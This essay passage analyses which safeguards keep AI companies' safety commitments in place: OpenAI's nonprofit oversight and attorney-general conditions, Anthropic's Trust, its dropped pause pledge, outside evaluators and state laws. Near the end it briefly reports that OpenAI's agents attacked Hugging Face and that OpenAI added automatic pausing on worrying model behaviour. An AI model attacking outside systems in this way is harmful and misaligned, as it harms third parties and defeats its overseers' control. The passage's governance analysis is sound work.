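Resigning can also cost AI staff more than it cost the journal editors. Kaelbling edited JMLR as part of her job at MIT, and most of the people who left *Lingua* had university salaries, so they could resign without losing their livelihoods. An AI engineer may forfeit millions of dollars in unvested shares. The resignation of two-thirds of a journal's board is therefore weaker evidence of strong feeling than the resignation of two-thirds of an AI laboratory's staff would be.

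The Bolivian study is more relevant to AI companies that want to prevent a split. Like safety and product teams, BancoSol's social workers and bankers brought different training and loyalties to the same decisions. An AI company can't copy Los Andes completely, because it needs experienced researchers who already have strong views. But it could make safety part of everyone's job by training all its engineers to test models for dangerous behavior and rewarding them for doing it well. This would work best when safety also helps the business, as it does when customers want a reliable model, and would help less when a safe decision means giving up a profitable release.

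Mass resignations also affect the mission differently in AI. The linguists wanted affordable research, and *Glossa* provided it whether or not anyone still read *Lingua*. Safety researchers want to prevent harm from powerful AI, including the systems their former employer is building. Even if they start a careful laboratory, the danger that made them leave may grow if the old one continues with fewer people to object.

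## Which safeguards keep a safety commitment in place

OpenAI's leaders promised computing power to the Superalignment team, and Google's leaders promised not to build AI for weapons. In both cases, the people who made the promise could drop it. Such a promise lasts only while leaders want to keep it, or while breaking it would do them more harm than good.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. A $1 million fine would take back 0.2% of that, even if regulators always found out. A committee with the power to block the release could prevent the whole gain if it heard about the missing tests in time and was willing to act. It therefore matters who can invoke a safeguard, who can change it, and what those people did when using it would have cost the company a lot of money.

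### Guardrails at a social enterprise

Digital Divide Data, which started in Cambodia in 2001, sells data entry and similar services and hires disadvantaged people to do the work. Its two goals can conflict, because customers want cheap and accurate work, while the people who most need a job may also need the most training.

Wendy Smith and Marya Besharov studied the organization's first ten years in *Bowing before Dual Gods* (2019). Its leaders kept changing how they pursued their social mission and their business goals but never gave up either. Smith and Besharov thought this was partly because the leaders believed that the two needed each other, even when they conflicted. They also credited what they called guardrails: formal structures, leaders with relevant expertise, and relationships with outside partners. Some guardrails protected the social mission and others the business, so if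 leaders leaned too far toward one, people who cared about the other could pull them back.

An AI company could have similar safeguards, such as a safety committee, executives who understand the technical risks, and outside evaluators. But these may be weaker than the commercial pressure on the company. Investors, customers and employees with shares all have reasons to object if the company neglects its business, while the safety mission may depend on a few researchers and directors, who can resign or lose their positions.

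A study of one successful organization can't show that its safeguards made it succeed, since some failed organizations may have had them too. It does suggest examining who can act when leaders gradually abandon a promise, as well as how the promise is worded.

### OpenAI's board and the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. The company later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could have challenged the plan in court because they oversee charities' assets.

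After more than a year of review, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed in October 2025 not to object to OpenAI's revised restructuring plan. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had obtained. It still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

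Several conditions bear directly on safety:

- The nonprofit alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, as Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* explains.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests, under a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a release, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.
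- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board (WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*).
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's rights. The nonprofit's directors must also meet their offices twice a year, and senior people from the company must do so every quarter, *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports.

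On safety issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, whereas the law normally expects directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its mission against other interests. A director who wants to delay a dangerous model therefore does not have to show that the delay is worth the lost revenue. But someone must first decide that the issue is one of safety, and a director who believes that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful companies could sincerely argue that a quick release serves the mission.

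If the same people sit on both boards, the nonprofit's directors are supervising themselves. The condition about separate directors addresses this problem. Two independent directors reduce it, but on most boards the others can still outvote them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is arguably a counterexample, but it may support his point because it lasted only five days.

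The committee's power to halt a release could prove more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal, but they would be much less likely to do so over a delayed product. The committee still needs accurate information from executives, which the directors in 2023 believed they were not getting. Its power would be better tested if it stopped a model that OpenAI's executives wanted to release. The abandoned Astra release in September 2026 is a weak test because OpenAI announced the decision as its own.

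The attorneys general have already changed OpenAI's plans, but they had the most leverage while the company was waiting for their decision. If OpenAI breaks a condition now, they will have to notice the breach and may have to go to court, which is slower than launching a product.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, while the co-founders control most other votes. The Trust and the founders as a group each hold this power through a single share with no claim on the company's profits. The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so it could outlast theirs.

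This arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders well against investors. Public stockholders together have at most 49.9% of the vote, and Amazon and Google hold shares that carry almost no votes. If investors wanted Anthropic to release a model the founders considered unsafe, they could not outvote the founders.

The founders face fewer limits, and a conflict among them could hand their power to investors. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public stockholders. Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority, but six could tie. Public stockholders would then effectively decide, and many of them will care mainly about returns.

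The blog AI Lab Watch argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail for anyone to be sure. Anthropic's filing to go public later gave much more detail, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can still overrule the Trust.

Anthropic described the Trust as having five trustees with expertise in areas including AI safety, national security and public policy. In October 2026, one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They can take expert advice, but they may find it harder than a specialist would to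 tell when Anthropic's own experts are too optimistic.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The board approves changes to the safety policy itself after consulting the trustees, who cannot veto them. No public dispute between the trustees and the founders has shown which side would prevail.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

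Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. It also promised to pause development and release if it could not add those safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic (2026) credits its safety policy with spurring it to develop better filters to block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards for some models, at a cost it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

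That same May, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows that a company can make a standard easier to meet just as it becomes binding.

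On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It gave three main reasons:

1. **Tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
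2. **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade officials and other companies to adopt stricter safeguards too.
3. **It could not meet the highest standards alone.** The research organization RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

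Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or if every serious competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It makes no firm promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure would probably be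 greatest. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and tell the board and the Trust afterward. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are creating the danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve it. This is a useful check on an argument that can justify almost anything, but it depends on someone recognizing that the argument played a major part in the decision.

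### What Anthropic did when it crossed a threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, automated research is a plausible cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if models normally became 9 times more capable each year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate of progress would make them 81 times (9 × 9) more capable in a year.

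On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the day before, the company's newest released model had probably not met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

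Anthropic no longer had a general promise to pause, but it still took several cautious steps. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. And it adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones.

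Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. If a company leads its competitors by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead, so this was a substantial sacrifice. The delay is good evidence that leaders who have dropped a promise may still act cautiously. But outsiders could not have required it and can't prevent Anthropic from ending it. The policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2 still listed the July version as current, and that version does not include the 14-day wait.

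Anthropic has also replaced some firm requirements with public goals that it grades itself. One goal was to build an automated system that found ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished nearly three months early. A public deadline can help staff who want resources for such a project, but Anthropic chose this goal and could have changed it.

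### Money and computing power

A reserved budget protects safety work only if managers can't take it back when a product team needs it. The Superalignment team's promised computing power did not have this protection, since managers still controlled the chips and the team had nobody outside the company to appeal to.

OpenAI's later commitments have been larger, but they do not ensure that its own safety staff get the computing power they need. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for work on health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The pledge does not specify how much will go to safety. Even a generous grant to outside researchers would not give OpenAI employees the chips they need to test an unreleased model.

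Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. Moving people away from products is a real sacrifice, and colleagues can easily see whether it has happened. But the company could easily move the engineers back. Its safety policy makes a senior officer responsible for ensuring the policy gets "sufficient resources", but doesn't set a minimum.

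A more durable commitment would specify a share of the computing power in use each quarter, so that the amount grew with the company. It would also put someone other than the product managers in control of that share and require the company to publish how much was used. Researchers would have a clear basis for complaint, and leaders would have to explain a shortfall before it had lasted a year.

### Outside evaluators

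Outside evaluators have no job at the company to lose if they contradict it. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them, and on what they can publish.

Under Anthropic's rules, an organization that reviews its risk reports cannot have a financial stake in the company, and the people doing the review cannot have close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers receive an almost complete copy of each report and can publish their disagreements, but not confidential details. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days.

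This kind of review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold because of models it expected to build. Read literally, the rule could therefore leave the company past the threshold without yet having a model that triggers a review. The Trust could still request one.

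METR, the evaluator that Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic, has already done some outside review of the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had understated the acceleration.

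Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but an earlier filing already contained a warning to investors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. Readers could not fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. The episode shows that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a company that gives it access, but not that the evaluator can stop what the company does.

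Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to require them across the industry. An evaluator who sees daily work could notice a skipped test before anyone writes a report about it. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. Evaluators also rely on employees to explain what they are seeing, and OpenAI's dismissals in October may have made its staff more guarded.

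Employees can also serve as a check. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, it had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. The company had about 5,600 employees that month, so 200 would be less than 4%. Anthropic said its growth had made secrecy more important. The smaller group may still include the people best able to spot an error, as long as executives do not choose only colleagues who agree with them.

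### What the law requires

Laws are harder for companies to change than their own policies. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can rewrite the safety framework it has to follow, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days of a material change. The law makes it risky for a company to break its commitments secretly, but the company can still weaken them if it discloses the change.

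Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may not be fully enforceable under this law. The company says it addresses legal requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. An employee who sees Anthropic break a promise in the policy would have to check whether the legally required document contains the same promise.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, so one maximum fine would be less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Bad publicity or a series of violations could cost much more. Anthropic is also now selling shares to the public, so investors could sue if it misled them about its safety practices. Rules against misleading investors apply to the document in which Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold.

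New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most such reports. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could compare a company's promises with its records, which outsiders normally can't see. But an audit can only confirm that a company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass and still take serious risks.

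GovAI describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for rules in the European Union. A voluntary promise can therefore have a lasting effect even if the company later drops it, because lawmakers may have made part of it a legal duty for everyone.

### The case for flexible commitments

A company that binds itself too tightly to its safety commitments can end up stuck with a rule that turns out to be bad. Anthropic once required a full round of safety tests at least every three months, and found that the schedule pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It also decided that an early threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate alone did not justify the safeguards it would have triggered.

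The argument about competitors is more controversial. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do useful safety research. OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, has contained a similar exception since April 2025, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

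Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others toward better practices. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees can spread a safety commitment by choosing where to work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company racing to build superintelligence so that it can set a good example also pushes others to race. He noted that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being in the lead. He also suspected that some recruits might cite a practice as a reason for joining because they thought Anthropic wanted to hear it, which would mislead competitors about what attracts people.

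Exceptions for competitors can also let every company keep going, even though a competitor's carelessness does not make a company's own model any safer. If three companies each promise to stop if the other two do, all three can continue without breaking a promise, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Such promises become useful only when each company can verify what the others are doing, which is why evaluators and laws matter.

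A company can also stop alone for a limited time. Anthropic judged that it could accept a delay of at least six weeks, and a company that could not delay for two years might still be able to delay for two months. Concern about competitors is therefore a better reason to limit the length of a promised pause than to drop the promise.

Some strict rules can also be easy to keep. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically, Fortune reported. No executive has to choose safety over a deadline at that moment, although executives could still change the system later.

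In Smith and Besharov's study, Digital Divide Data's leaders could change their methods because other people were in a position to object if they went too far. An AI company could similarly let its experts revise technical tests quickly but require an outside body's consent before weakening a major promise. It could also announce such a change several weeks ahead. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the nonprofit's rights, whereas Anthropic can publish a new safety policy on the day it takes effect. Advance notice would give employees time to object while leaders could still change their minds.

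### Tested and untested safeguards

Some of these safeguards have already been tested when using them had drawbacks or was unwelcome. Others are too new to have been tested, or their holders have not yet had to use them against determined leaders.

| Safeguard | Who can invoke it | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | | | |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit, after notice to the attorneys general | The 2023 dismissal lasted five days |
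| Attorneys general oversee OpenAI's charitable assets | Officials in California and Delaware | State lawmakers | OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control and made 20 concessions in 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's leaders | Its board, after consulting the Trust | It encouraged better safeguards, but Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |
| OpenAI's promised computing power for safety | OpenAI's managers | The same managers | The team received far less than 20% |
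| **Partly tested** | | | |
| Outside evaluation of Anthropic | Evaluators with the company's permission; the Trust can also demand a review | Anthropic | METR publicly disagreed with a risk report but could not block a decision |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | State lawmakers | Companies publish frameworks, but it is unclear how much the fines deter them |
| **Untested** | | | |
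| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | The committee | The nonprofit, after notice to the attorneys general | No known case of it stopping a model that executives wanted to release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading | No public dispute with the founders |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research | Anthropic's leaders | The same leaders | Announced in November 2026 |
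| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State officials and, in Illinois, independent auditors | State lawmakers | Both take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028 |
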